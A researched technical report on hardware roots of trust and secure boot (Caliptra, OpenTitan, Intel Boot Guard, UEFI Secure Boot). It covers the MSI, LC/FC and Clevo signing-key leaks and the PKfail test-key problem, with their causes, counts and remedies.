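# Signing-key leaks and provisioning failures in hardware roots of trust

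## What a hardware root of trust is and which keys it depends on

A hardware root of trust is the hardware and first code that a device trusts without checking, and that all its later checks depend on. It decides which firmware (the low-level software that controls a device's hardware) may run, and it signs statements about what the device is running. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Trust Standards for Communication Networks and Future Digital World*, describe it as the start of a chain of trust. They add that designers commonly build it in hardware because malware cannot alter hardware.

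Some roots of trust are separate chips, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security microcontroller common in PCs and servers. Others are blocks inside a larger processor. Many designs are proprietary, but two have public documentation. The company lowRISC released one of them, OpenTitan, which *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) describes as the first open-source silicon root of trust. The other is Caliptra, a block for data-centre processors, graphics chips and drives. Its specification, maintained by the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance (2025), states that Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips.

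### The building blocks

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's rules for electronic signatures, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output. A 48-byte hash can therefore stand in for a firmware image of many megabytes.

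A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The owner must keep the private key secret but can share the public key. Each verifier's copy of the public key must still be protected from tampering, because an attacker who replaces it with his own can pass off his signatures as the owner's.

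A certificate ties a public key to its owner. A trusted party, the certification authority, signs the key and the owner's name together. In a certificate chain, each key signs the certificate of the next, starting from a root key that the checker already trusts. NIST points out that without a binding of this kind, anyone with a key pair could sign a message and claim that the President of the United States had signed it.

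Boot ROM is read-only memory that holds the first code a chip executes. The manufacturer fixes its contents in the silicon, so neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can rewrite them later.

A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit, which the factory can set and nobody can reset. Chips use fuses to store settings, key hashes and secrets. In Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance assigns 512 fuse bits to an obfuscated device secret, 384 to a hash of the manufacturer's public keys and 128 to the security version number, a counter that lets the chip refuse old firmware. Another bit disables the version check.

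### Secure boot and attestation

In secure boot, the chip's boot ROM checks the firmware's signature against a public key, or against a public key whose hash is in the fuses, and refuses firmware that fails. The only secret is the firmware signing key, the private key whose signature makes a device accept firmware as genuine. The manufacturer keeps that key and the chip needs no secret for the check, so an attacker who reads the fused hash learns nothing useful.

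In attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings with a private key that no one else should have, and a remote party, the verifier, checks the signature. This key is stored in the chip, which is often in a building that the verifier does not control.

Secure boot and attestation can fail independently. If an attacker steals a firmware signing key and signs a malicious image, secure boot will run it. But a boot ROM like Caliptra's still hashes the image before starting it, so the attestation report contains an unfamiliar hash. A verifier can detect the image by comparing that hash against a list of known firmware, but not by checking only whether the firmware had a valid signature. If an attacker instead steals an attestation key, they can use another machine to sign reports that appear to come from the chip, even if the chip itself boots only genuine firmware.

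### From power-on to a checked report

Caliptra's specification is detailed enough to follow one chip through the whole sequence. The factory has already programmed the fuses, and the manufacturer has issued a certificate for the chip's identity.

1. Power-on logic starts the boot ROM of the root of trust before almost anything else on the chip runs.
2. The hardware reads the device secret from the fuses, where it sits as ciphertext, and decodes it with a key built into the circuitry. It uses the plain value to derive the chip's identity and then clears it at once. Software never sees it.
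3. The ROM derives an identity key pair, which comes out the same at every boot. It also derives a second, local identity, which mixes in random bits that the chip's owner may have fused after delivery.
4. The firmware image arrives with the manufacturer's public keys attached. The ROM hashes those keys, compares the result with the fuses, makes sure that nobody has revoked the key in use, and then checks the signature and the security version number. Caliptra firmware also carries the signature of the chip's owner. If the owner's key hash is in the fuses too, the chip will not boot without a signature from that key.
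5. Before it runs the first stage of firmware, the ROM hashes it and derives a new secret from the hash. From that secret comes a new key pair, and the ROM signs a certificate for it with the local identity key. The certificate lists the firmware hash, the version number, and the chip's life-cycle and debug settings.
6. The first stage does the same for the main firmware, hands it the resulting secret and key, and keeps its own to itself. The main firmware now has an attestation key.
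7. A verifier sends a nonce, which is an unpredictable number used once. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns the attestation report with the certificate chain.

Steps 5 and 6 follow a scheme called DICE, from the industry body Trusted Computing Group. With F as a one-way mixing function, the derivation in outline is:

secret₁ = F(secret₀, hash of first-stage firmware, security state, owner key)

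secret₂ = F(secret₁, hash of main firmware)

If one bit of the firmware changes, or somebody opens the debug port, the chip derives different keys and the old certificates no longer match them. Because F is one-way, compromised late-stage firmware cannot work back to the device secret. OpenTitan works similarly. Its *Identities and Root Keys* includes the life-cycle state, the debug mode and the hash of the boot ROM in the formula for the first derived key, and its *Device Attestation* requires early boot code to wipe its secrets from memory before later stages run. CHIPS Alliance reports that Caliptra boots and builds its chain in under 200 milliseconds.

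The verifier then confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a replay of an old report. It checks the signature on the report and every certificate up to a root key in its own store. Last, it compares the reported hashes and settings with the values it accepts. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineering community's reference model for attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues separate the information by origin. The chip supplies only the evidence. The reference values, and the endorsement of the chip's ability to produce trustworthy evidence, typically come from the manufacturer.

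The verifier never inspects the chip itself. A report that passes every check shows that someone with access to a certified private key signed the nonce and the reported values after the verifier sent the nonce. The verifier has to infer that the signer was a genuine chip in the stated condition, and this inference depends on the manufacturer having kept its keys secret and run its factory properly. A customer may find that easy to assume, but a state bound by an AI treaty would have less reason to assume it when reading reports from a rival's chips.

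### The keys and who holds them

A hardware root of trust depends on five keys or secrets. Manufacturers usually keep the ones they hold in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates and uses keys without releasing them unencrypted.

| Key | Who holds it | What follows if someone copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | The chip or device manufacturer | The thief can sign firmware that every device fused to trust that key will boot. |
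| Device secret | One chip, in its fuses; also the factory, if it generated the secret outside the chip and kept a record | The thief can derive that chip's identity and every key below it, and so pose as that chip running any firmware he names. |
| Attestation key | One chip, which derives it again at each boot | The thief can sign false reports as that chip, running the firmware that the key's certificate names. |
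| Issuer key | The manufacturer, in an HSM connected to the production line | The thief can certify any number of chips that do not exist. |
| Manufacturer's root key | The manufacturer, which needs it only to certify issuer keys | The thief can create issuer keys of his own, and every verifier has to replace the root it trusts. |

The remedies vary as much as the damage does. If a firmware signing key is stolen, Caliptra can revoke it by having a fuse burned in a revocation mask, and the chip then uses the manufacturer's next key. CHIPS Alliance allots four bits of the mask to the manufacturer's elliptic-curve keys, so this can be done only a few times. Each chip keeps accepting the stolen key until its fuse is burned.

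A device secret has no such spare. The identity key derived from it cannot be renewed, and the key's certificate lasts until the last second of the year 9999, so expiry gives no practical protection after a leak. Caliptra partly addresses this with the local identity of step 3. An owner who receives a new chip can fuse fresh random bits into it, and a thief who copied the device secret earlier, at the factory or in transit, cannot derive the resulting identity. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges two limits. The owner must still be sure of communicating with the real chip when first registering the local identity, because a thief with the device secret could register a forged one instead. The measure also fails against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance while the chip is away for repair.

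An issuer key is awkward to revoke for a different reason. If verifiers reject everything it signed, they reject genuine chips along with forged ones, unless the manufacturer has a trustworthy list of the certificates it meant to issue. The certificate chain on Nvidia's AI chips raises the same problem.

### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a leaked secret key. Thieves may take the key from a company's servers, as with the firmware keys that leaked from the computer maker MSI, or extract it from a chip. The signature algorithm still works as designed, so signatures made with the stolen key pass verification just as legitimate ones do.

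A device can also trust a key that was never secret. Engineers need keys to test secure boot long before a product ships, and they often use one that circulates widely or appears in public sample code. If that key's hash ends up in the production fuses, an attacker can sign firmware the device will accept without having to steal a key. To guard against this, OpenTitan labels each firmware-checking key in the fuses as test, production or development, as described in *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. A chip accepts a test key only in its unlocked test states or in the state for returned and faulty parts.

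That barrier works only if the chip is in the right life-cycle state, and leaving it in the wrong one is itself a failure. A life-cycle state is a fused setting that marks a chip as being in test, production or repair mode, and so determines which debug and programming functions are open. Caliptra receives it from the surrounding chip as three bits, one for whether debugging is locked and two for the life-cycle stage. In the unlocked states, the hardware clears the secrets. The failure is subtler when a chip leaves the factory debug-locked but still marked as "manufacturing". CHIPS Alliance classes that state as secure, but the boot ROM still accepts factory requests, including one to generate a new device secret for programming into the fuses. According to *Secure Boot*, OpenTitan's boot ROM skips one of its two signature checks, the one meant to withstand quantum computers, whenever the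 chip is in an unlocked test state.

Attestation can reveal that a chip is in the wrong state. Caliptra's certificates carry flags that show whether a chip is unprovisioned, still in manufacturing or open to debugging, but the flags help only if the verifier checks them. A stricter design would prevent certificates made in debug mode from chaining back to the identity the manufacturer signed. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, listed this property among the goals of its Caliptra review.

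The fourth failure is issuing a certificate for a key or chip that should not have one. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists two things that the factory must install, the fuses and the identity certificate, and the certificate can be wrong even when every fuse is right. The chip generates a certificate request containing its public key, and factory equipment carries the request to the HSM that signs it. An attacker who controls that equipment can substitute his own request and obtain a genuine certificate for a private key he generated himself, even though no secret leaks and the issuer key never leaves its HSM. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 of Caliptra did not by itself prevent this; version 2.0 protects the integrity of the requests. Birkholz and colleagues state the general rule that when a key is generated on the chip, the factory does not have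 to guard a secret but must still protect the path of the public key. A factory could also load one device secret into several chips, so that they all share one certified identity.

An ordinary firmware bug differs from the four failures above mainly because an update can fix it. The manufacturer signs a corrected version with a higher security version number, and chips that have installed it reject older versions. Under DICE, the corrected firmware also gets new attestation keys, so anything the bug exposed at that level becomes useless once verifiers require the new version. In the four failures, the code may work exactly as written. The chip verifies a valid signature, or the verifier accepts a valid chain, but the wrong party holds the key or the factory made a mistake. New firmware cannot reset a fuse, replace a device secret or recall a certificate, and if the firmware signing key itself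 has leaked, an attacker can sign updates too.

The distinction between a bug and a key leak blurs when a bug exposes a key. If a firmware flaw lets an attacker read the attestation key, a patch fixes the flaw. If the flaw is early enough in the boot sequence to expose the device secret, a patch still fixes it, but the attacker keeps the secret that identifies the chip.

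## Leaked firmware signing keys: Intel Boot Guard, MSI and later cases

The best-documented leaks of firmware signing keys involve Intel Boot Guard, the secure-boot scheme for PCs with Intel processors. Boot Guard keys leaked from three PC manufacturers between 2022 and 2025: first LC/FC, which builds computers for Lenovo, then MSI, then Clevo. The private keys were in ordinary files, among source code or inside a software package, so nobody had to attack a chip to get them.

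### How Boot Guard checks firmware

A PC starts from UEFI firmware (often still called BIOS), which is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. Anyone who can write to that chip can replace the firmware, and Boot Guard is designed to stop the PC from running the replacement. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warns that people often confuse Boot Guard with UEFI Secure Boot. Secure Boot runs later and checks software such as the operating system's loader. According to the developer guide *Intel® Boot Guard*, Boot Guard verifies the manufacturer's firmware, which Secure Boot assumes is trustworthy.

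*Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), by the firmware-security company Binarly, explained how Boot Guard works when Intel had not publicly documented it. Binarly relied partly on its researchers' earlier reverse engineering.

1. At power-on, the processor reads a pointer at a fixed memory address and follows it to a table in the flash chip. The table lists where the start-up components are.
2. The processor loads a microcode update, which is a patch to its own internal instructions. Intel signs the update, and the processor's fuses hold a hash of the matching public key.
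3. The microcode update carries the hash of another Intel public key. With it, the processor checks Intel's signed start-up module, the Authenticated Code Module, and loads the module into protected memory inside the processor.
4. The module obtains the hash of the PC manufacturer's public key from the platform's fuses. It uses this hash to check the Key Manifest, a small signed file.
5. The Key Manifest contains the hash of a second manufacturer key. The module uses that hash to check another signed file, the Boot Policy Manifest.
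6. The Boot Policy Manifest contains the hash of the first block of firmware, the Initial Boot Block. The module hashes the block itself and compares the two values.
7. If they match, the block runs. It then has to check the rest of the firmware, by a method that each manufacturer chooses.

From step 4 onwards, the chain of trust is:

fused hash → Key Manifest → Boot Policy Manifest → Initial Boot Block → rest of the firmware

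Intel holds the private keys for steps 2 and 3, and the PC manufacturer holds those for steps 4 and 5. The Boot Guard keys that leaked were the manufacturer's.

### What each leaked key breaks

The leaks also included keys that have other jobs in a PC's firmware.

| Leaked key | What a thief can do with it | Replacement on PCs already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Key Manifest key | Sign a Key Manifest that names his own policy key, and so get any firmware past steps 4 to 6 | Impossible, because the fuses hold its hash |
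| Boot Policy Manifest key | Sign a policy that contains the hash of his own first block, and so get past steps 5 and 6 | Possible through a firmware update |
| Image-signing key | Sign update packages that the PC's own update program accepts | Possible, but slow |
| Intel OEM platform key | On some platforms, sign the boot policy and some auxiliary firmware, and unlock debugging | Unclear |
| Sensor-hub key | Sign firmware for the block that handles the PC's sensors | Unclear |

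The Key Manifest key is the most damaging one to leak. Every check still succeeds when a thief uses it, because the key matches the fuses. Binarly advised treating the affected machines as if they had no Boot Guard.

Binarly explains that if only the Boot Policy Manifest key leaks, the manufacturer can issue a firmware update with a new policy key and a new Key Manifest that identifies it. However, the old Key Manifest still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can write to the flash chip could restore it along with a policy signed by the leaked key. The repair is complete only if the manufacturer also raises the Key Manifest's security version number and the platform then rejects the lower one.

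Binarly thinks the two levels are deliberate. A manufacturer can use one Key Manifest key for a whole product series and a different policy key for each model, which limits the damage from a leaked policy key and makes it repairable. This works only if the manufacturer keeps the two keys separate. Binarly found that Lenovo had used the same key for both manifests in devices from its ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre lines, and Clevo's two keys leaked together in one program.

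The Intel OEM platform key is harder to assess. OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, here means the company that sells the PC. According to Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), the key verifies the Boot Policy Manifest on the affected platforms, along with firmware for power management and the sensor hub. It also signs tokens for what Intel calls Orange Unlock, a state that lets someone with a USB connection control the execution of the manufacturer's parts of the system. A further state, Red, opens everything, but only to Intel. Matrosov and Pagani of Binarly later called this key more powerful than a Boot Guard key. In 2023, Binarly had been more cautious, saying that the key might be left over from pre-production builds and that production hardware should reject such keys.

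### The MSI breach of 2023

MSI, a Taiwanese manufacturer of motherboards, laptops and graphics cards, confirmed a cyberattack in early April 2023. It reported "no significant impact on financial business" in a notice quoted in Sophos' *Attention gamers! Motherboard maker MSI admits to breach, issues rogue firmware alert*. A ransomware group called Money Message claimed responsibility and said it had taken 1.5 terabytes of data, including firmware source code and private keys. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) recounts that the group demanded $4 million and that MSI urged its customers to download firmware only from its official website. MSI did not pay, and the group began to publish the data.

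On 5 May 2023 Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, announced that the published files contained signing keys. The fullest count came two years later from Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*:

- four Boot Guard keys, which affect 116 MSI devices
- 27 image-signing keys, which affect 57 MSI products
- one Intel OEM key, which affects 14 devices from several manufacturers

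The affected MSI products use three successive generations of Intel processors (Tiger Lake, Alder Lake and Raptor Lake), according to Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*. Binarly found the Intel OEM key on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. The key also appeared in source code from ASUS, so MSI was not the only company with a copy.

Some accounts, including Binarly's own analysis of July 2023, give 166 products for the Boot Guard keys, which is very probably a one-digit error for 116. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023) and Vumetric's *Intel investigating leak of Intel Boot Guard private keys after MSI breach* (2023) had both reported 116 in May, citing Matrosov, and Matrosov and Pagani repeated that figure in 2025.

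Binarly gets these totals by searching a large collection of firmware images for the public halves of leaked private keys. Anyone with a leaked private key can derive the public half and search for it, because firmware images contain the manufacturer's Boot Guard public keys uncompressed. The totals are numbers of product models, not PCs sold, and they omit any model whose firmware is missing from the collection. Finding a key in an image also does not prove that the factory enabled Boot Guard, because some boards ship with the relevant fuses unset.

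Binarly also checked whether the intruders had altered MSI's firmware before MSI distributed it. It compared the images on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that nobody had implanted malicious code.

### The LC/FC and Clevo leaks

The LC/FC leak came first, in the autumn of 2022. A user named LCFCASD created a GitHub repository called ICE_TEA_BIOS, which held 6 gigabytes of firmware material for Intel's Alder Lake processors, including Intel's reference code, a version from the firmware supplier Insyde and Lenovo's adaptation. Matrosov and Pagani write that it remains unclear whether the user made a mistake or acted maliciously. Duo attributes the leak to an intrusion at an outside manufacturer.

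In its first assessment, Binarly counted eight Boot Guard keys, a pair for each of four product lines, but found no firmware on the market that used them. The Intel start-up module in the leaked material had its debug flag set. Binarly inferred that the keys belonged to debug builds and that devices relying on them would most likely never reach the public.

That turned out to be wrong. By July 2023 Binarly had found one of the leaked keys on devices from Intel and Supermicro, a server manufacturer. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani counted five Boot Guard keys and one sensor-hub key, affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. The Boot Guard count may have fallen from eight because some of the original key pairs were duplicates. A search in the weeks after a leak that finds no devices using the leaked keys is therefore weak evidence that the keys are harmless, even when a specialist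 runs it.

Clevo, which builds laptops and firmware that other companies sell under their own brands, published its own keys in a firmware update package. The package contained user manuals, firmware images and some of Clevo's internal tools. The private keys for both manifests were embedded in one of those tools, BootGuardKey.exe, and also stored unencrypted in some of the package's files. Someone described the find on Win-Raid, a hobbyist forum, and Thierry Laurion reported it to Binarly in March 2025.

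Binarly searched its collection and found 15 firmware images that used the leaked keys. Matrosov and Pagani describe all 15 as Gigabyte images, but the table in Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 12 for Gigabyte laptops, one for an XPG laptop and two under only a generic notebook name. Several are versions for the same model, so the 15 images cover 11 models or firmware lines. The most recent dates from 4 February 2025, about a month before Laurion's report.

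CERT/CC published a notice about the leak on 13 October 2025, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed it the next day as CVE-2025-11577 (NVD, *CVE-2025-11577 Detail*, 2025). According to CERT/CC, Clevo has apparently withdrawn the package but has announced no remedy for laptops already in use. CERT/CC advises owners to check whether they have affected firmware and to watch for unauthorised changes to it. As of October 2026, Clevo's appears to be the most recent publicly known leak of Boot Guard keys.

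An extortion gang broke into MSI's systems, Clevo shipped the keys to its customers, and the cause of the LC/FC leak is disputed. In all three cases, engineers had stored the keys as plain files alongside the code or tools they were working on, so anyone who copied the folder also got the keys.

### What an attacker still needs

A leaked Boot Guard key is useful to an attacker only if they can write their firmware to the flash chip. CERT/CC names two ways to do this: physical access and a privileged software update mechanism. Binarly adds a third, a flaw in the PC's write protection for the chip. Binarly rated the severity of the Clevo leak 7.6 out of 10, assuming an attacker with physical access.

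For some MSI products the requirement is much lower, because the image-signing keys leaked as well. Binarly (2023) describes an attack that needs only administrator rights on the running operating system and no further flaw in the firmware:

1. The attacker modifies the firmware and signs it with the leaked Boot Guard keys.
2. He packs it as an ordinary update and signs the package with the leaked image-signing key. On these products that key belongs to the update format of AMI, a large firmware supplier.
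3. He installs the package with AMI's standard update tool, which accepts the signature.
4. At the next start, Boot Guard accepts the firmware too.

Binarly counted 57 products on the market that are vulnerable to this attack. The malicious firmware would survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the hard drive, because it isn't stored on the drive. According to TechPowerUp, Matrosov suggested that attackers could deliver it as a second stage after an ordinary phishing attack. Binarly reports that other researchers signed a modified image for an MSI device with the leaked keys and flashed it successfully.

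Security specialists disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Bud Broomhead, the head of a company that secures connected devices, told Dark Reading that the threat to MSI devices was "relatively low" because an attack takes so many steps, but John Bambenek, a threat researcher, expected a long tail of incidents over several years. Broomhead's argument is fair for criminals who attack remotely and have easier targets. It is much weaker for someone who handles the machine in transit or repair, and it fails for the machine's owner, who can open the case and rewrite the chip at any time. Matrosov described Boot Guard to Duo as a feature that should prevent firmware changes even by someone with physical access.

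Binarly, CERT/CC and Intel have not reported any real attack that used one of these keys. However, Binarly warns that most security products would not notice such a change to the firmware, so attacks could have gone undetected. Attestation could expose the altered firmware, but only if trusted code measures it before it runs.

### Intel's account and Binarly's reply

Intel responded to the leak in a May 2023 statement to Duo, stressing that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these are not Intel signing keys.

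Intel's product-security team, posting as IPAS_Security, later gave a fuller account in *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*. It said that Intel keeps its production signing keys in HSMs and that, to the team's knowledge, none had leaked. It described the Intel keys in the various leaks as test or pre-production keys, which Intel gives to manufacturers to help them develop firmware. The team rejected press claims that the leaks had left billions of computers vulnerable, but acknowledged that some of the test keys had ended up in production systems despite Intel's documentation and training. It referred the owners of those systems to their manufacturers. Alongside the post, Intel published a technical paper on how PC firmware uses keys and how to protect them.

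Binarly replied in November 2023, objecting mainly that nobody validates the products manufacturers ship. Without such a check, no one can tell whether a manufacturer has followed Intel's guidance, even if that guidance is perfect. Binarly added that most tools for generating signing keys are designed to read the private key from the file system. This encourages engineers to store private keys as files, the habit that caused the leaks.

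Binarly and Intel also disagreed about why products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel's own server division had the same Boot Guard keys, which should never happen if each manufacturer generates its own. In July 2023 Binarly guessed that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers. Intel's paper gave the simpler explanation that some production systems used example keys from Intel's reference code. This fits the facts better, since the LC/FC repository did contain that code. But Binarly asked why Intel's server division would use example keys in production, and Intel's public post doesn't answer that.

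Most of what the two sides assert is compatible. The only possible exception to Intel's account of its production keys is the sensor-hub key from LC/FC. Binarly thought this key signs Intel's own sensor-hub firmware, while Intel's general statement implies that it is a test key. The public evidence does not settle the point. The safety of Intel's keys makes little difference to the owner of an affected PC, because steps 4 to 6 of the boot sequence depend on the manufacturer's keys. A thief who controls those steps does not need to forge anything from Intel.

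Part of the validation Binarly demands would be easy to do. Since the public keys are readable in every image, Intel or anyone else could compare published firmware with a list of example keys and leaked keys, which is how Binarly finds affected products. This check catches only keys already known to be bad, so the MSI keys would have passed it until the gang published them.

Intel's position does not appear to have changed. In 2024 Binarly reported test keys in another part of PC firmware, a problem it named PKfail. Intel's *PKFail* (2024) referred customers to the same technical paper and stated that the Intel products on Binarly's list had reached end of life and would receive no updates.

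### Why a fused hash stays in place

Boot Guard stores the hash of the Key Manifest key in fuses because an attacker with full control of the flash chip cannot change them. The manufacturer burns in the hash at the factory, and the PC then accepts only Key Manifests signed with that key. If a firmware update could replace the hash, an attacker could use one to substitute the hash of their own key. But because the hash is permanent, the PC still accepts manifests signed with the original key after that key leaks.

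The manufacturer is also tied to the leaked key. If MSI signed its next update with a new Key Manifest key, the key would not match the fused hash, and the manifest would fail at step 4. Every later update for those PCs, even one that fixes an unrelated flaw, therefore has to carry a signature from the leaked key. Manufacturers can use new keys only for boards whose fuses they have not yet burned.

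In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani calculated the share of each year's firmware that used a leaked Boot Guard key, based on images in Binarly's collection released from 2020 to 2025. The share rose sharply around 2023, which they link to the MSI and LC/FC keys, and was still above zero in 2025 even without the Clevo images. They attribute this persistence to the fused hash. Because their figures count firmware releases, they show that manufacturers were still issuing images signed with leaked keys two or three years after the leaks, but not how many vulnerable PCs are in use. That number can fall only as people scrap the machines.

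The manufacturer can still make the flash chip harder to reach. It can replace the image-signing keys, which blocks the attack that uses administrator rights, though the replacement will probably take months if not years, according to Kaspersky's *MSI leak*. It can also fix flaws in the chip's write protection. Neither measure stops someone who attaches a programming device to the chip.

### Designs that can revoke a key

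Other roots of trust avoid this problem by accepting more than one key from the start, as Caliptra does with the revocation mask described above. The secure-boot requirements of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, call for a design that lets the owner revoke or rotate the key that verifies signatures.

Intel has used a more flexible scheme in its D5005, an accelerator card with a reprogrammable chip. According to Intel's *Security User Guide* (2020), the card rejects any image signed directly with the root key. The root key only approves code-signing keys, each with a numbered ID, and those keys sign the images. The code-signing keys are more likely to leak because engineers need them for each release, but the card can reject one by its ID. The root key can stay offline. Boot Guard's design has the same two levels, but a manufacturer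 loses the protection if it stores both keys in one folder.

Supporting several keys takes little extra silicon; the larger expense is in running such a system. One hash can cover a whole set of keys, so Caliptra needs only a few more fuse bits, for a mask, than it would for a single key.

The manufacturer must generate the spare keys before the first chip ships, because the fused hash covers them. It must then keep them secret for the life of the product and store them apart from the key in daily use. A spare on the same server as the current key would leak along with it. Four slots per board would not have helped MSI if it had stored all four keys with its source code. Matrosov and Pagani argue that the industry should move its keys into HSMs, and extra slots make that more pressing because more keys could leak.

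Revocation also has to reach every device, and some owners never install the update that burns the fuse. An attacker who has already installed his own firmware can leave the fuse unburned. Anyone who relies on many chips would therefore need evidence of each chip's fuse state, not just the manufacturer's announcement that it has revoked a key.

Burning a fuse cannot be undone, even if the manufacturer does it by mistake. Once a key is revoked, the chip rejects all firmware signed with it, including old recovery images and the firmware on spare parts in a warehouse. The manufacturer therefore has to re-sign all of this firmware with another key before revoking the old one. Faulty or malicious code that burned every bit in the revocation mask could leave a chip that accepts no firmware, so the design has to restrict which code can burn these bits and when. Caliptra has so few key slots that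 a manufacturer using it cannot routinely retire keys.

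## Test keys and published example keys in shipped products

A test or example key reaches a shipped product when nobody replaces a key that a supplier included in its customers' code or that an engineer copied from a standards document. The product then trusts a key that many companies hold or that anyone can look up.

This differs from a theft like the one at MSI because nobody has to break into anything. Better custody would not have helped, because a manufacturer can keep all its own keys in an HSM and still ship a product that trusts somebody else's. The Boot Guard keys from Intel's reference code ended up in production systems through the same mistake.

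### What the Platform Key controls

The most widespread case is PKfail, which affects UEFI Secure Boot, the check on software such as the operating system's loader. Secure Boot uses four stores of keys and hashes:

- The allow list (db) identifies software that may run.
- The forbidden list (dbx) identifies software that may not.
- The Key Exchange Keys (KEK) authorise changes to both lists.
- The Platform Key (PK) authorises changes to the Key Exchange Keys.

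According to NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware checks the forbidden list first, then the allow list, and treats software on neither list as untrusted. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that the Platform Key typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer. Microsoft often holds one of the Key Exchange Keys.

Anyone with the private half of the Platform Key can make the PC run their own software at start-up with Secure Boot switched on, although the key does not sign that software directly. They enrol their own Key Exchange Key and use it to add the software to the allow list. Binarly confirmed this on a Gigabyte computer. The attacker needs administrator rights on the PC but does not need to exploit a software flaw, because the request to the firmware is correctly signed.

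### How AMI's test key reached products

AMI is one of three main suppliers of the development kits that manufacturers use to build PC firmware. It included a test Platform Key in its kit and expected each manufacturer to replace the key. The key's certificate is named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". AMI told CERT/CC that it provides such keys for development, not production.

The warning had no effect because only a person could act on it. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) notes that UEFI firmware compares signatures with the keys in its local database and does not examine a certificate's other attributes. No automatic check stopped a manufacturer from using a key with that name in production firmware. Expiry dates did not help either. Binarly found one of AMI's test certificates, which had expired in November 2021, in firmware released in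 June 2024.

Phoenix Technologies, a competitor of AMI, told CERT/CC that at least one customer of every independent firmware vendor had failed to replace the test keys.

For most of these keys, an attacker would have to get the private half from AMI or one of its customers. But one private key became public when someone put it on GitHub with firmware source code, in a file encrypted with a four-character password. Binarly describes this person as an alleged employee of a contract manufacturer.

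The key leaked in January 2023 and Binarly recognised it in early 2024, though published accounts differ. A timeline in Binarly's July 2024 report puts the leak in 2022. Press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) dates Binarly's discovery to January 2023, which seems to be the date of the leak instead. Matrosov and Pagani later gave exact dates: the user created the repository on 18 January 2023, the Internet Archive copied it on 14 April, the user deleted it in May, and AMI had the remaining copies taken down on 6 June. These dates fit the body of Binarly's report, which says the original repository was available for at least four months and its copies for five.

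### How many products were affected

Binarly searched its collection of UEFI firmware for Platform Keys that were clearly not meant for production. The collection held about 80,000 images, according to Matrosov and Pagani, covering more than ten years and all the major manufacturers. In its disclosure, Binarly reported:

- More than 10% of the images contained an untrusted Platform Key. Among images from the previous four years the share was 8%.
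- There were 22 different untrusted keys.
- The list of affected devices had almost 900 entries.
- The oldest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

The key whose private half was available online appeared in 364 products, from gaming laptops to server motherboards. An attacker targeting those products only has to download the private half.

Like Binarly's Boot Guard figures, these figures count firmware images and models, not PCs in use. An image can also contain a test key that the PC never uses. Binarly found AMI's key in the firmware of Dell's XPS 8960 desktop and confirmed from the memory of a running machine that the key was active. On other Dell product lines, an extra module replaced AMI's values with Dell's own.

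A vulnerability record from 2016, CVE-2016-5247, described the problem well before 2024. Binarly found that the number of affected images kept rising for a while after that record, fell between 2017 and 2020, and then rose again. In 2019 the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates to Linux users, began searching images for the words "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP". The search missed keys that manufacturers had stored in compressed form.

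Binarly also opened a website where anyone could upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported 10,095 different images, of which 791 contained an untrusted key. He gave the affected share as 8.5%, but he had divided 791 by the 9,304 safe images, and the share of all images is 7.8%. The uploads came from people who had heard of the problem and wanted to check a particular machine, so they are not a random sample. They included firmware for medical devices, cash machines and voting machines, which does show how far the keys had spread.

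Sixty-one of the uploaded images contained a test key from the firmware supplier Insyde, generated in 2011. Binarly had previously seen this key only in old products, but some of the images also held a manufacturer's certificate from 2024, so Pagani concluded that the key was in devices still on sale.

### Why this key can be replaced

A PC keeps its Platform Key in rewritable memory, not in fuses like a Boot Guard hash, so a manufacturer can replace the key with a firmware update. CERT/CC reports that Microsoft and its partners have published a tool that replaces the test keys on affected PCs. Replacing only the Platform Key would leave in place any entries that an attacker had used the old key to add to the other three stores. Binarly therefore advises treating affected devices as compromised and checking or replacing all four stores.

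Supermicro told CERT/CC that its latest firmware no longer had the problem, but Intel's affected end-of-life products will not get an update.

In May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani reported finding no affected devices released so far that year, and suggested that the industry might have eliminated the problem for good. That is encouraging, but the finding covers only a few months of releases and relies on a collection that had earlier led to an underestimate of how widely Insyde's key had spread. The number of affected releases also fell after 2016, then rose again.

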